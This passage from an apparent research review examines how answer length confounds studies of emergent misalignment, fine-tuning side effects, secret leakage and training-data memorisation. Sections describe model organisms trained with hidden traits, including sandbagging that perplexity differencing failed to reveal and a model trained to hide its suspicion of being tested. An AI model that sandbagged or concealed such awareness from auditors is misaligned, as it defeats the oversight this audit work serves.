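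### Which conclusions change

The length-matched run weakens the claim that a few dozen good examples can make a model resistant to later harmful data. It also gives researchers a reason to check answer lengths in other repair experiments, though it does not show that those repairs depended on length. The GPT-4o experiment used code and health advice rather than financial advice, and both kinds of good data worked. Askin and colleagues repaired models with many kinds of data, but they designed their experiment to compare subjects and tasks, not lengths, and did not misalign the repaired models again.

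Whether emergent misalignment exists is a separate question from how easily it can be repaired. Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves, and the controls used by Domingues and colleagues are much better evidence on its existence than a repair experiment. Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust the effect is. Their findings support this as a claim about reversing the effect, but much less as a claim about its initial appearance.

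There is other evidence that the form of training answers matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the model features that drive misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, but concluded that a relevant subject was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the answers (of which length is only one part) or phrasing typical of language models also played an important role.

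### How long examples can dominate training

One possible mechanism is how a training program averages its errors. Rao and colleagues did not test this or state which averaging rule they used.

For each token of a desired answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The program combines these losses into one number for a batch of examples and changes the model to reduce it. If example i has Nᵢ tokens with losses ℓᵢₜ, and the batch has n examples, two common rules are:

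Average over tokens: L = (Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ Nᵢ)

Average over examples: L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/Nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ ]

Suppose a batch has one answer of 50 tokens and one of 500.

| Rule | Weight of the 50-token answer | Weight of the 500-token answer | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 9% | 91% | 1/550 in both |
| Average over examples | 50% | 50% | 1/100 in the short answer, 1/1,000 in the long one |

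With the first rule, the long answer counts ten times as much as the short one. Its actual influence may be smaller, because tokens that the model already predicts confidently change the model very little. With the second rule, both answers count equally, but each token in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer.

Neither averaging over tokens nor averaging over examples is ideal when lengths vary widely. According to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), averaging over tokens lets long examples dominate the updates, while averaging over examples encourages brevity. The training examples for LLaDA2.0-Uni, a model for text and images, differed in length by up to two orders of magnitude, and its developers chose a weighting between the two methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same trade-off for reinforcement learning.

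This mechanism fits experiments that mix safe and harmful answers in one batch. It fits the work of Rao and colleagues less well, because they trained on safe and risky answers in separate phases. If the program averages the loss over tokens, a batch of long safe answers has the same total weight as a batch of short risky ones. Long answers in one phase would outweigh short answers in another only if the program added up the losses without dividing by the number of tokens.

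Long answers could still have a stronger effect because a batch of them averages over more tokens. This makes each update less noisy, so successive updates may push the model more consistently towards safe behaviour. Rao and colleagues observed smaller gradients (the signals that determine each update) in the safe phase than in the risky ones. They suggest the model was resisting misalignment, but averaging over longer answers could also produce smaller gradients. More safe text could also cause more of the forgetting that the commenter on Tennant and colleagues suspected.

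### Choosing training data by length

Length can also become a confounder before training starts, when researchers select their examples. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) simply selected the longest answers for training. An LLM judge may favour the resulting model's answers because they are longer, so mathematics problems with known solutions are a fairer test of such a selection rule.

A selection rule can also favour length unintentionally. Many developers select answers that the model in training is already likely to produce, as measured by the average log-probability per token. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that this average favours answers with long reasoning steps, where a step is roughly a sentence, even though dividing by the number of tokens seems to correct for length.

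The cause is the first token of each step. At the start of a step, the reasoning can go in many directions, so the model gives a low probability to whichever token comes next. The rest of the step is easier to predict. If the first token has log-probability f and the others average a, a step of n tokens has the average

a + (f − a)/n.

With f = −6 and a = −0.5, a 10-token step averages −1.05 and a 60-token step averages −0.59. The longer step scores better even though its remaining tokens are no more predictable. In a real example from Wang and colleagues, an eight-token step beginning with "But again" averaged −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41.

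They propose two corrections. ASLEC-DROP leaves the first token of every step out of the average, which would give both steps in the worked example a score of −0.5. ASLEC-CASL keeps the first tokens but uses a form of length regression, which predicts an answer's average log-probability from three variables: the average for first tokens, the average for all other tokens, and the share of tokens that begin a step. It then subtracts the part due to that share. Across all their data, the coefficient for the share was −0.68. Shortening steps from 20 tokens to 10 raises the share from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers the score by 0.034, as if every token had become 3.3% less probable.

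To test the corrections, Wang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four reasoning models. They used different methods to select 4,000 of these 16,000 answers and trained a new model on each selection. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Selection rule | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 59.4% | 15.8% |
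| Shortest answers | 71.2% | 20.8% |
| Random, equally from the four models | 73.2% | 24.2% |
| Longest answers | 77.8% | 26.7% |
| ASLEC-DROP | 77.8% | 28.3% |
| ASLEC-CASL | 80.0% | 30.8% |

The uncorrected rule did much worse than random selection. On MATH500, it scored 13.8 points below random selection and 20.6 points below ASLEC-CASL. Much of ASLEC-CASL's benefit therefore came from removing a harmful bias, and less from identifying unusually good answers. Part of the harm may have come from a lack of variety, since the uncorrected rule took too many answers from a single model that wrote long steps.

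The same rule favoured answers that had longer steps but were shorter overall. Selected answers averaged about 9,800 tokens and rejected ones about 15,400. A researcher who checked only total length would have concluded that the rule favoured short answers. Adding total length to the regression barely changed the selection's results, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 80.0% to 78.6%.

Choosing the longest answers worked as well as ASLEC-DROP on MATH500. This supports the old rule on a test where a judge's preference for length cannot affect the score, but it doesn't show that extra words make better training data. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, and Wang and colleagues used length as a stand-in for difficulty. The model may have learned more from the harder problems than from the longer answers.

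## A Korean model that stopped giving financial warnings

Fine-tuning a model to write more briefly can also change what it tells its users. Han, of ThakiCloud, trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer in short Korean prose instead of long lists. The model then left out most of the risk warnings it used to give on questions about investments. Han first tried a regression on length to find out how much of this loss came from brevity, but did not trust the result, and so ran a second experiment that assigned the same target lengths to every model.

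### How the training changed the answers

The training data consisted of 519 prompts, each with an answer that a rule-based program had rewritten in the desired style. None of the training's aims concerned warnings or safety. Han compared the model's answers to 637 other prompts before and after training.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 |
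| Median number of sentences | 22 | 2 |
| Answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| Answers with headings | 85.1% | 0.0% |

The first length is a minimum because of the generation cap. Without the cap, the median was about 1,480 characters. ThakiCloud has also released a model with this kind of style training. In its description of the release, *ThakiCloud/Qwen3.8-27B-Human-KO* (2026), the hosting company Featherless gives a median of 220 characters and advises users to ask explicitly when they want a longer document.

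Shortening an answer makes it worse if it removes a warning the reader needs. Korea Investment Management, for example, warns investors on its website that deposit insurance does not cover its products, that they may lose their principal and that they bear the loss themselves. Natixis' internal rules for Korea, the *Investment Recommendation Standards*, forbid staff to omit key information that could significantly affect an investor's decision.

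Han took five warnings of this kind from the model rules of the Korea Financial Investment Association, an industry body, and wrote 48 prompts about investments. Forty called for at least one warning, and the other eight asked only for plain information. Each model answered every prompt three times without being told to include warnings. That gave 456 cases per model in which a particular warning should have appeared.

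Two automatic detectors searched the answers for warnings. The strict one looked for wording close to the official rules, and the loose one accepted a wider range of phrases. The table also includes a third model, which Han had trained to give the warnings.

| Model | Warnings found, strict detector | Warnings found, loose detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6% | 36.4% |
| Style-trained | 6.1% | 14.0% |
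| Disclosure-trained | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Both detectors show the rate of required warnings dropping by about 22 percentage points after the style training. The relative drop is larger because the original model already left out most of these warnings. It is nearly four fifths with the strict detector and about three fifths with the loose one.

### Why Han rejected the regression

Han's first analysis predicted whether a warning would appear from two variables, the model and the logarithm of the answer's length. In its simplest form, such a regression is

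log-odds of a warning = a + b · S + c · log(length),

where S is 1 for the style-trained model and 0 for the original. The coefficient b is then the difference between the models at equal length. Without length in the equation, b was clearly negative. With length included, it became positive, as if the style training had made the model more likely to warn investors and only its brevity had hidden this.

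A rough calculation shows how the sign can flip. On the strict detector, the log-odds of a warning fell from −0.96 to −2.73, a drop of 1.77. If we borrow the median lengths from the 637 general prompts, the logarithm of length fell by about 2.17. The adjusted difference is therefore roughly

b ≈ −1.77 + 2.17c,

which is positive whenever c is above 0.82. At that value, doubling an answer's length multiplies the odds of a warning by about 1.8. The conclusion thus depends almost entirely on c, and c is easy to overestimate. A question about a complicated product may call for both a longer answer and more warnings, in which case c includes an effect of the question. There are also few answers of similar length from the two models with which to check the result.

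Han's own reason for dropping the regression was that length is a post-treatment variable, so adjusting for it removed part of the effect the regression was supposed to measure.

### The experiment with assigned lengths

In the replacement experiment, Han put a neutral length instruction of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's general behaviour before the user's question. Han tested the original, style-trained and disclosure-trained models at all four lengths on an expanded set of 192 prompts. Of these, 160 called for at least one warning, which gave 608 cases for each model at each length.

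No answer reached the token limit, and the servers used identical settings for all three models apart from the model's name.

Han then compared the answers by requested length rather than actual length, so if a model wrote 500 characters when asked for 800, its answer stayed in the 800-character group. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Grouping the answers by actual length would have brought back the problem with the regression, because each model partly determines how long its answers are.

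The next table shows each model's difference from the original in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the style-trained model.

| Target length | Style-trained, strict | Style-trained, loose | Disclosure-trained, strict | Disclosure-trained, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.2) | +61.5 | +59.7 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 (−2.3 to +1.6) | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) | +76.5 | +70.7 |
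| 400 characters | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | +82.1 | +71.2 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | +81.9 | +71.7 |

When both models received the same length instruction, most of the gap in warnings disappeared. At 100 and 200 characters, the style-trained model gave about as many warnings as the original. At 400 and 800 characters it gave somewhat fewer, with a gap of 3 to 5 points, compared with 22 when the models chose their own length.

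The disclosure-trained model shows that a short answer can still contain the warnings. To build it, Han instructed a teacher model to include disclosures, kept the answers that passed a rule-based filter, and trained the style-trained model further on 1,076 of them with the instruction removed. The resulting model wrote a median of 204 characters on the general prompts. Even with a target of 100 characters, it gave about 60 points more of the required warnings than the original model did. Because its training answers had passed a filter, it may have learned phrases that automatic rules recognise easily. However, the loose detector, which Han specified separately from the strict one, also showed a large gain at every length.

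A short answer can therefore still include warnings, but the model has to select what to keep, and neither the original nor the style-trained model gave warnings much priority. For this reason, Han describes the result as a fall in unprompted warnings, not a loss of the ability to give them.

### How much of the loss length explains

The remaining gap of 3 to 5 points is a sizeable share of the original model's warnings. Han gives the differences between models at each length but not the underlying rates. However, no model can give more than 100% of the warnings, so the disclosure-trained model's lead of about 82 points means that the original gave at most 18% of them at 400 and 800 characters on the strict detector. The style-trained model's shortfall of 3.3 to 4.4 points is therefore at least 18% to 25% of the original's warnings. That is still well below the loss of nearly four fifths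 without assigned lengths.

Some of the remaining gap could be due to length. If the style-trained model tended to write less than it was asked to, its answers in the 800-character group would still have been shorter than the original's. Grouping answers by assigned length keeps the comparison fair but leaves this imprecision. However, the largest target was only about half the original model's natural length. The gap grew from close to zero at 200 characters to about 4 to 5 points at 800, so it could be larger at 1,500.

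The experiment shows that a short length target is enough to produce most of the loss. As Han acknowledges, it does not show that brevity caused the loss in the style-trained model. The style training might also have made the model less likely to mention risk at any length, and an instruction to write 100 characters may change an answer's priorities as well as its length.

The missing rates would help explain why the two models converged at 800 characters. The style-trained model may give more warnings when it writes more, or the original may give fewer when it writes less. The original gave 27.6% of the warnings at its natural length and at most 18% at 800 characters, although on a larger set of prompts, so at least part of the convergence probably came from the original giving fewer warnings. If the style-trained model's rate also rose well above 6.1% at 800 characters, that would be much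 stronger evidence that brevity had been suppressing its warnings.

### What the detectors may have missed

Both detectors search for word patterns, and nobody has checked them against human readers. Their agreement also varies by model. Of the warnings that the loose detector found, the strict one also found 67.5% for the original model, 43.8% for the style-trained model and 98.6% for the disclosure-trained model.

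The style training may have changed the wording of warnings as well as their number. Among answers whose level of formality Han could score, the share in a formal register fell from 93.9% to 50.9%. A detector built around official phrases could miss casual warnings, which would make the loss look larger than it was. But the strict detector also found 14 warnings in the original model's answers that the loose one missed, 13 of which were the same standard clause about investor responsibility in an unexpected word order.

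Han suspected that length caused the disagreement between the detectors, but the assigned-length experiment did not support this. Agreement rose with target length only for the disclosure-trained model, and showed no clear trend for the original and style-trained models. The main result has the same direction on both detectors, but its size depends on what counts as a warning.

The identity of the models behind the disclosure figures is also not fully verified. Han warns that an experimenter who connects to another team's server gets normal-looking answers and records data from the wrong model without noticing. Asking the server for its model's name reduces this risk but does not prove which weights are loaded. This matters here because testing the original model twice would produce a gap of zero. The differences at 400 and 800 characters make that particular mistake unlikely.

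The disclosure test also used a single trained version of each model. Repeating the test three times measures the variation between answers, but not how much the result would change if Han trained the model again.

### Training on answers cut to the same length

Han also used KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, to check whether short training answers change a model's behaviour even when the test leaves no room for long ones. Some KoBBQ questions ask which of two people fits a description when the context doesn't contain the answer. The correct choice is "unknown", and choosing a person often means following a stereotype. The original model chose a person in 18.59% of 8,139 such questions. The models only had to pick an option, with a cap of 16 tokens, so answer length could not affect the score in the way it affected the warnings.

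To separate the effects of the training answers from those of fine-tuning in general, Han trained control versions on the same 519 prompts with the same settings, changing only the answers. One used the teacher model's long answers unchanged. Another used the same long answers, each cut at the end of a sentence to about the length of the style rewrite for that prompt. A third used new answers that were short but kept hedges and clarifying questions. Han trained every version three times with different random seeds.

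| Training answers | Median length of training answers | Median length of the model's own answers | Change in how often it chose a person, three runs (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rewrites | 143 | 115 | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Full teacher answers | 1,076 | 1,294 | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Teacher answers cut short | matched to the rewrites | 1,306 | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
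| Short answers with hedges | 153 | 195 | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

Training on the style rewrites made the model choose a person more often, and training on the full answers made it do so less often. Their means differed by 2.34 points (95% interval 1.18 to 3.60, accounting for questions built from the same template). However, only one of the three style runs differed clearly from the original model, so the evidence is stronger for a difference between the two kinds of training answer than for a change from the original.

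The results for the shortened answers fell between the range of the style runs and the range of the full-answer runs. Han had decided in advance that length would be the likely cause if they fell within the first range, and that the rewriting would be the cause if they fell within the second.

Shortening the answers had also removed content, because answers usually open with a commitment and questions and qualifications tend to come later. The share of training answers with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, the share with a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with a request for more information from 25.4% to 7.1%. The training answers were therefore less cautious as well as shorter, a possibility that Rao and colleagues also left open when they shortened their safe answers.

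Training on the shortened answers did not make the model brief, either. Its answers had a median length of about 1,300 characters, almost the same as after training on the full answers. The generation cap may hide some difference between the two groups, but neither learned to write answers of around 143 characters.

One plausible explanation, which Han did not test, is that a shortened answer is identical to the start of a long one. The only new thing the model can learn from it is to stop early, and that depends on a single end-of-text token in each example. The style rewrites and the short answers with hedges, which did make the model's answers shorter, differed from the long answers from the first sentence on.

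The short answers with hedges were meant to show whether caution or length mattered more, but the three runs disagreed too much to tell. Their results spanned 4.23 points, compared with less than 0.9 for each of the other versions. One run chose a person more often than any style run, and another did so less often than any full-answer run. These training answers also differed in other ways. About 15% of them ended with a question, compared with 3% of the style rewrites, and the model that wrote them had seen parts of the teacher's answers. Han concludes that the form of the training answers matters but that the experiment cannot show which feature is responsible.

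Across the six style and full-answer runs, the length of the model's answers had a correlation of −0.965 with the change in how often it chose a person. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that length was the cause, but it only shows that the two groups differed, since the gap between them accounted for 93% of the variation in length. Within the style group, the relationship was reversed. The run with the longest answers (a median of 152 characters) had the largest increase in choosing a person, and the run with the shortest (74 characters) had the smallest.

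### How often the model answers

Han also separated how often a model chose a person from whom it chose. Let A be the share of ambiguous questions on which it chose a person, and L the share of those choices that followed the stereotype. The rate of stereotyped answers is S = A × L, and the change between two models is exactly

ΔS = L₀ · ΔA + A₁ · ΔL,

where 0 marks the first model and 1 the second. In the main comparison, the style training raised S from 16.02% to 17.16%. Of this increase of 1.14 points, 1.13 came from choosing a person more often and only 0.01 from a change in L.

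The small change in L doesn't prove that the model's preferences stayed the same, because the two models chose a person on partly different questions. A later stage of training, which taught the style-trained model to abstain more, shows that L can mislead. Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share of all choices rose from 86% to 93%. The model had already given nearly all of those 535 answers before this stage. The training removed an even larger proportion of the choices that went against the stereotype, so the bias per answer appeared to rise even though users would have seen far fewer stereotyped answers.

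## Secrets and trained traits that leak into text

Output length can confound studies of leakage, in which a model reveals private information from its prompt or a hidden trait from its training. Researchers often count an answer as leaking if it contains any leak at all. Longer answers have more room for a leak, so the measured rate rises with length even if the chance of a leak in each sentence stays the same.

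### Why longer answers leak more often

Suppose every 100 words have the same chance h of containing a leak, whatever the rest of the text says. A text of L hundred words then stays clean with probability (1 − h)^L, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^L.

If h is 2%, a 12-word text has a 0.24% chance of leaking and a 450-word text has an 8.7% chance. This chance, P, grows almost in proportion to length when it is low and levels off as it approaches 100%.

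Leaks also add up over a series of tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) measures how often a personal detail has leaked into the wrong setting at least once as an assistant completes more tasks. After 48 tasks, the rate was about 26% for the original model and below 5% after a new kind of training. A constant 0.6% chance of a leak per task would be enough to reach about 26%.

The formula assumes that leaks occur at a steady rate. This assumption is wrong if, for example, a model reveals a secret through its choice of topic, which it makes only once.

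### Secret words in jokes, essays and stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a piece of writing. None of the stories contained the secret word, so a search for it would have found no leaks at any length. The themes were more revealing. When the secret was "violin", one model described finding an old stringed instrument and drawing a bow across it.

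Holtzman and West tested for such clues by showing a model two texts that it had written with different secret words and asking which one went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used 15 words and compared every pair of texts in both orders, with each of the pair's two words as the target, which makes 420 comparisons per model for each kind of text.

The table shows how often the guesses were right and the accuracy we would expect for essays and short jokes if they differed from stories only in length. The expected accuracy assumes that the guesser is right whenever there is a clue and otherwise guesses at random, so accuracy is ½ + P/2. For Llama 4, 79.3% accuracy on stories implies that P is 58.6% and h is about 18% per 100 words.

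| Text | Average words | Llama 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 450 | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 70.5% | 41.9% |
| Long jokes | 450 | 56.7% | 59.8% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 43.3% |
| Essays | 380 | 71.4% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 45.2% | 49.5% |
| Essays, expected from length | 380 | 76% | 75% | 75% | 68% | – |
| Short jokes | 12 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 54.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
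| Short jokes, expected from length | 12 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | – |

The short jokes showed no leakage, but their length alone would predict almost the same result, and an experiment of this size can't distinguish 51% from 50%.

The essay results are much harder to explain by length. Essays were only slightly shorter than stories, so length alone would predict 68% to 75% accuracy for Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but the guesses were close to chance or below it. Long jokes were as long as stories, but accuracy on them was 23 points lower for Llama and 18 points lower for Opus. The formula doesn't apply to GPT-5.4, whose stories led the guesser to the wrong text more often than the right one.

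Holtzman and West suggest that the rigid five-paragraph form left less room for the secret to influence an essay. The models could still choose their topics, and Llama leaked its secret through that choice, writing about live music when its word was "violin". The other models may have used the same few topics whatever the secret was.

Similarly, in the short jokes, Opus told the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a joke about a library for the other four. Without a secret, it told the library joke all 15 times. The atom joke therefore showed that Opus had a secret. But a stock joke can't reveal which word the model is hiding, and making it longer wouldn't help unless the model had to make new choices.

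The percentages are less certain than 420 comparisons would suggest, because they come from only 15 texts per model for each kind of writing. A single text with an obvious giveaway affects 56 comparisons. But the leakage in stories recurred with 15 randomly chosen common nouns, where accuracy was between 60% and 70% for the four models other than GPT-5.4. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised accuracy on DeepSeek's stories from 77.6% to 93.6%.

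### Limiting the length of medical answers

A better test varies output length while keeping the task the same. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had models answer medical questions using patient records that contained invented sensitive facts, such as homelessness or drug misuse. An answer counted as a leak if it revealed at least one of these facts.

Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano leaked private information in 54.6% of its answers, even with a prompt to protect privacy. A limit of 100 words reduced this to 14.8%, while the average usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. Both figures rose again with limits of 300 and 500 words.

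In a separate sample, GPT-5-nano's answers averaged 652 words. If its unrestricted answers here were about as long, the formula converts their 54.6% leakage rate to an 11.4% chance of leaking per 100 words, not far below the 14.8% that Guan and colleagues observed with the 100-word limit. But a word limit also makes the model choose what to include, so the drop in leakage may not come only from having fewer opportunities to leak.

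Answer length was a poor guide to which models leaked most. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers of any model that human raters checked. The raters found leaks in 41% of those answers, compared with 69% of Gemini 3 Flash's, which averaged 276 words. Comparing models therefore can't replace an experiment that changes the length of one model's answers.

The automatic detector may also have worked less well on long answers. It caught 90.7% of the leaking answers that people identified across seven models, but only 57.8% of GPT-5-nano's. Guan and colleagues suggest the detector, which processes long answers in chunks, misses information spread across several chunks. If so, their experiment underestimates the effect of length. But the detector missed none of the leaking answers from Qwen 3.6, which were the second longest at 436 words, so the cause may be something else about GPT-5-nano's writing.

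### When the length itself reveals the secret

An answer's length can reveal a secret even if its words don't. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026) gave models a digit to keep secret and had them respond to 178 real user prompts. They then trained a decoder for each model to infer the digit from response length alone.

The decoder was right 22.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano, 53.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing every digit from the responses before measuring them barely changed the decoder's accuracy, so the models were not simply writing the secret down. Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

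For GPT-5.4, length revealed the digit most often, in 41.3% of trials, compared with 18.8% for the frequency of digits in the text, 12.5% for writing style and 10.0% for a numerical summary of the text's meaning.

These results come from 80 test trials per model. The decoder only had to choose among ten secrets, all of which it had seen in training, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone could reveal a password or a sentence.

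Length itself leaks the secret here, so it is not a confounder. A researcher who compared only responses of equal length would remove that leak and might conclude that the model had kept the secret. Making every response the same length could also be a defence, but Fairoze and colleagues did not test it. It would probably not be enough for Opus, because the digit could still be identified from the summary of meaning in 61.3% of trials when the text contained no digits.

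Training a decoder on a particular model can also uncover clues that an ordinary reader misses. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a given personal memory had been in Opus's context when it wrote emails and other routine texts. The classifier's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an LLM judge that looked for explicit mentions. The guessers in the secret-word experiment had no such training, so the jokes and essays may have contained clues they missed.

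### Models trained with hidden traits

A leak can also come from a model's training. Researchers deliberately train models, called "model organisms", to behave badly or oddly, partly to test whether an auditor can discover the behaviour. If the behaviour appears in unrelated text, the auditor's job is unrealistically easy.

Perplexity differencing, a method introduced in 2026, looks for such leaks. Its developers gave each model about 10,000 openings of three tokens, taken from ordinary text or code, and let it continue each one for up to 100 tokens. They then compared how predictable each continuation was to the trained model and to a reference model, such as the same model before the special training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text of n tokens is to a model:

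Perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(token) ]

They ranked the continuations by the reference model's perplexity minus the trained model's. A high score means the text is likely under the trained model but unlikely under the reference model. They tested 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and for the vast majority, the top-ranked continuations revealed something about the hidden training.

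Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, so a continuation doesn't score higher just for being long. But the average can hide a short leak in a long text. Suppose a continuation contains ten revealing tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.5 under the trained model and −6 under the reference model, and all other tokens have −1 under both. The difference in perplexity is 31 if the continuation has 20 tokens, but only 1.9 if it has 100. Differences in length wouldn't affect the ranking this way if nearly all continuations ran to the 100-token limit.

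The developers describe only the 100-token limit and report no comparison of shorter and longer continuations, so their results can't show how leakage changes with length.

The main figure reported for each model is how many of the top 100 continuations were revealing, using whichever type of opening and prompt format worked best. This is good evidence that a model leaks and that the ranking finds the leaks. It isn't a leakage rate, because the top 100 were deliberately selected from about 10,000. Comparing two models' counts would also be risky if one typically wrote longer continuations.

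A count of zero doesn't prove that a model has no hidden trait, since the trait might appear only after 100 tokens or under other conditions. The method failed to reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in models that researchers had trained to sandbag.

Estimating how often a model leaks requires a sample that wasn't selected for leaks. Another group of researchers examined 18,584 completions from 14-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on invented documents about a fictional AI system. Of these, 15.2% mentioned the system or its developer. In a sample of 300 that did, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt. This suggests that about 6% of all completions contained an unprompted leak, though that rate depends on how much the models wrote.

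A fixed limit on answer length makes it easier to compare versions of a model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, used that copy to generate more numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations. They asked each generation to choose an animal, limited answers to 50 tokens, and counted those that mentioned an owl. The rate was 100% for the owl-trained model, 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

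Longer answers probably don't explain this pattern, because every generation had the same length limit and models usually name a favourite animal early in the answer. But a rate of zero can still be misleading. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet an activation probe still detected the trait on every prompt.

Training a model to have a trait sometimes also changes the length of its answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained not to write about its suspicion that it was being tested. The training examples were existing answers with such remarks cut out, and the trained model's answers were shorter too. A count of answers that mention testing could therefore fall both because the training discouraged such remarks and because shorter answers have less room for them.

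### Rates per answer, per word and at a fixed length

The share of answers that leak is the most relevant figure for someone whose secret is at risk, because one leak can do the damage however long the answer is. But it is a poor way to compare how careful two models are if one writes much more than the other.

Dividing the rate by length solves this only when leaks are rare. The table uses the formula to compare answers of 150 and 600 words.

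| True chance per 100 words | Answer length | Answers with a leak | Rate divided by length, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 words | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 600 words | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 150 words | 28.4% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 600 words | 73.8% | 12.3% |

At 20%, the model with longer answers looks safer after the division, although both are equally careful. The reason is that an answer with several leaks counts only once. Solving the formula for h avoids this problem:

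h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/L)

Measuring leaks per word still assumes that they occur at a steady rate. If a story's setting reveals the secret, the first paragraph may contain most of the evidence, and a rate per word will make a longer story look safer than it is.

Guan and colleagues also report the share of sensitive facts that leaked, which was 42.7% for GPT-5-nano with the privacy instruction. Using a share corrects for the number of secrets in each record but not for the length of the answer, because a longer answer has more room to reveal each fact.

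Researchers can measure leaks at a fixed length even if the leak rate isn't steady, by letting the models write freely, cutting every text to its first 100 words, and counting the leaks in what remains. Unlike a word limit in the prompt, this doesn't change how the model writes, though it misses any later leaks. Repeating the count at 200, 300 and 400 words would show how leakage builds up. Doing the same with Holtzman and West's stories, starting with the first 12 words, would also show how much a guesser can learn from an excerpt as short as a joke.

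## Repeated sampling of memorised and unlearned text

A longer answer has more room for a stray hint. But when a leak means reproducing a particular text word for word, longer texts are less likely to leak because the model has more chances to get a word wrong. An attacker can make up for this by trying again. The measured leak rate therefore depends on the text's length and the number of attempts, as well as on what the model has memorised.

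### The probability of an exact copy

The usual test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a target, often of 50 tokens each. The experimenter gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the target. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so a single attempt gives a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed using the probability of the target instead. For a prefix x and a target of ℓ tokens, y₁ to y_ℓ, it is

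p = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁).

One pass of the whole passage through the model gives every factor, so the experimenter doesn't have to draw any samples. The chance that at least one of n independent samples matches the target is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a chance of success c therefore takes

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

samples. The table applies both formulas to targets in which every token has the same probability.

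| Probability of each token | Target length | Probability of the whole target | Samples for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 tokens | 0.36 | 6 |
| 0.98 | 100 tokens | 0.13 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 50 tokens | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.90 | 100 tokens | 0.000027 | about 86,700 |

Doubling the length of a text squares the probability that a sample reproduces it in full. This matters little for a text the model has memorised almost perfectly, but it makes a less well memorised text too unlikely to reproduce by repeated sampling.

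Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that later tokens in a real passage can be up to ten times as easy to extract as earlier ones, so extra length usually reduces the chance of extraction less than the table suggests. They also found that 33% to 42% of passages were easier to extract with a shorter prefix, although longer prefixes helped on average. A fair comparison therefore also has to keep the prefix the same.

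Greedy decoding can miss a memorised text because of a single token. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the model Pythia 12B used greedy decoding and reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token target. The correct next token was the second most likely, so the model produced a different one and never returned to the target. With sampling, it would produce the whole target 16.2% of the time.

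The decoding method can reverse a ranking of models. On 10,000 emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts. In Tiwari and Suh's experiments, random sampling needed between 3 and 81 attempts per passage to extract more than greedy decoding.

### Why each length needs its own threshold

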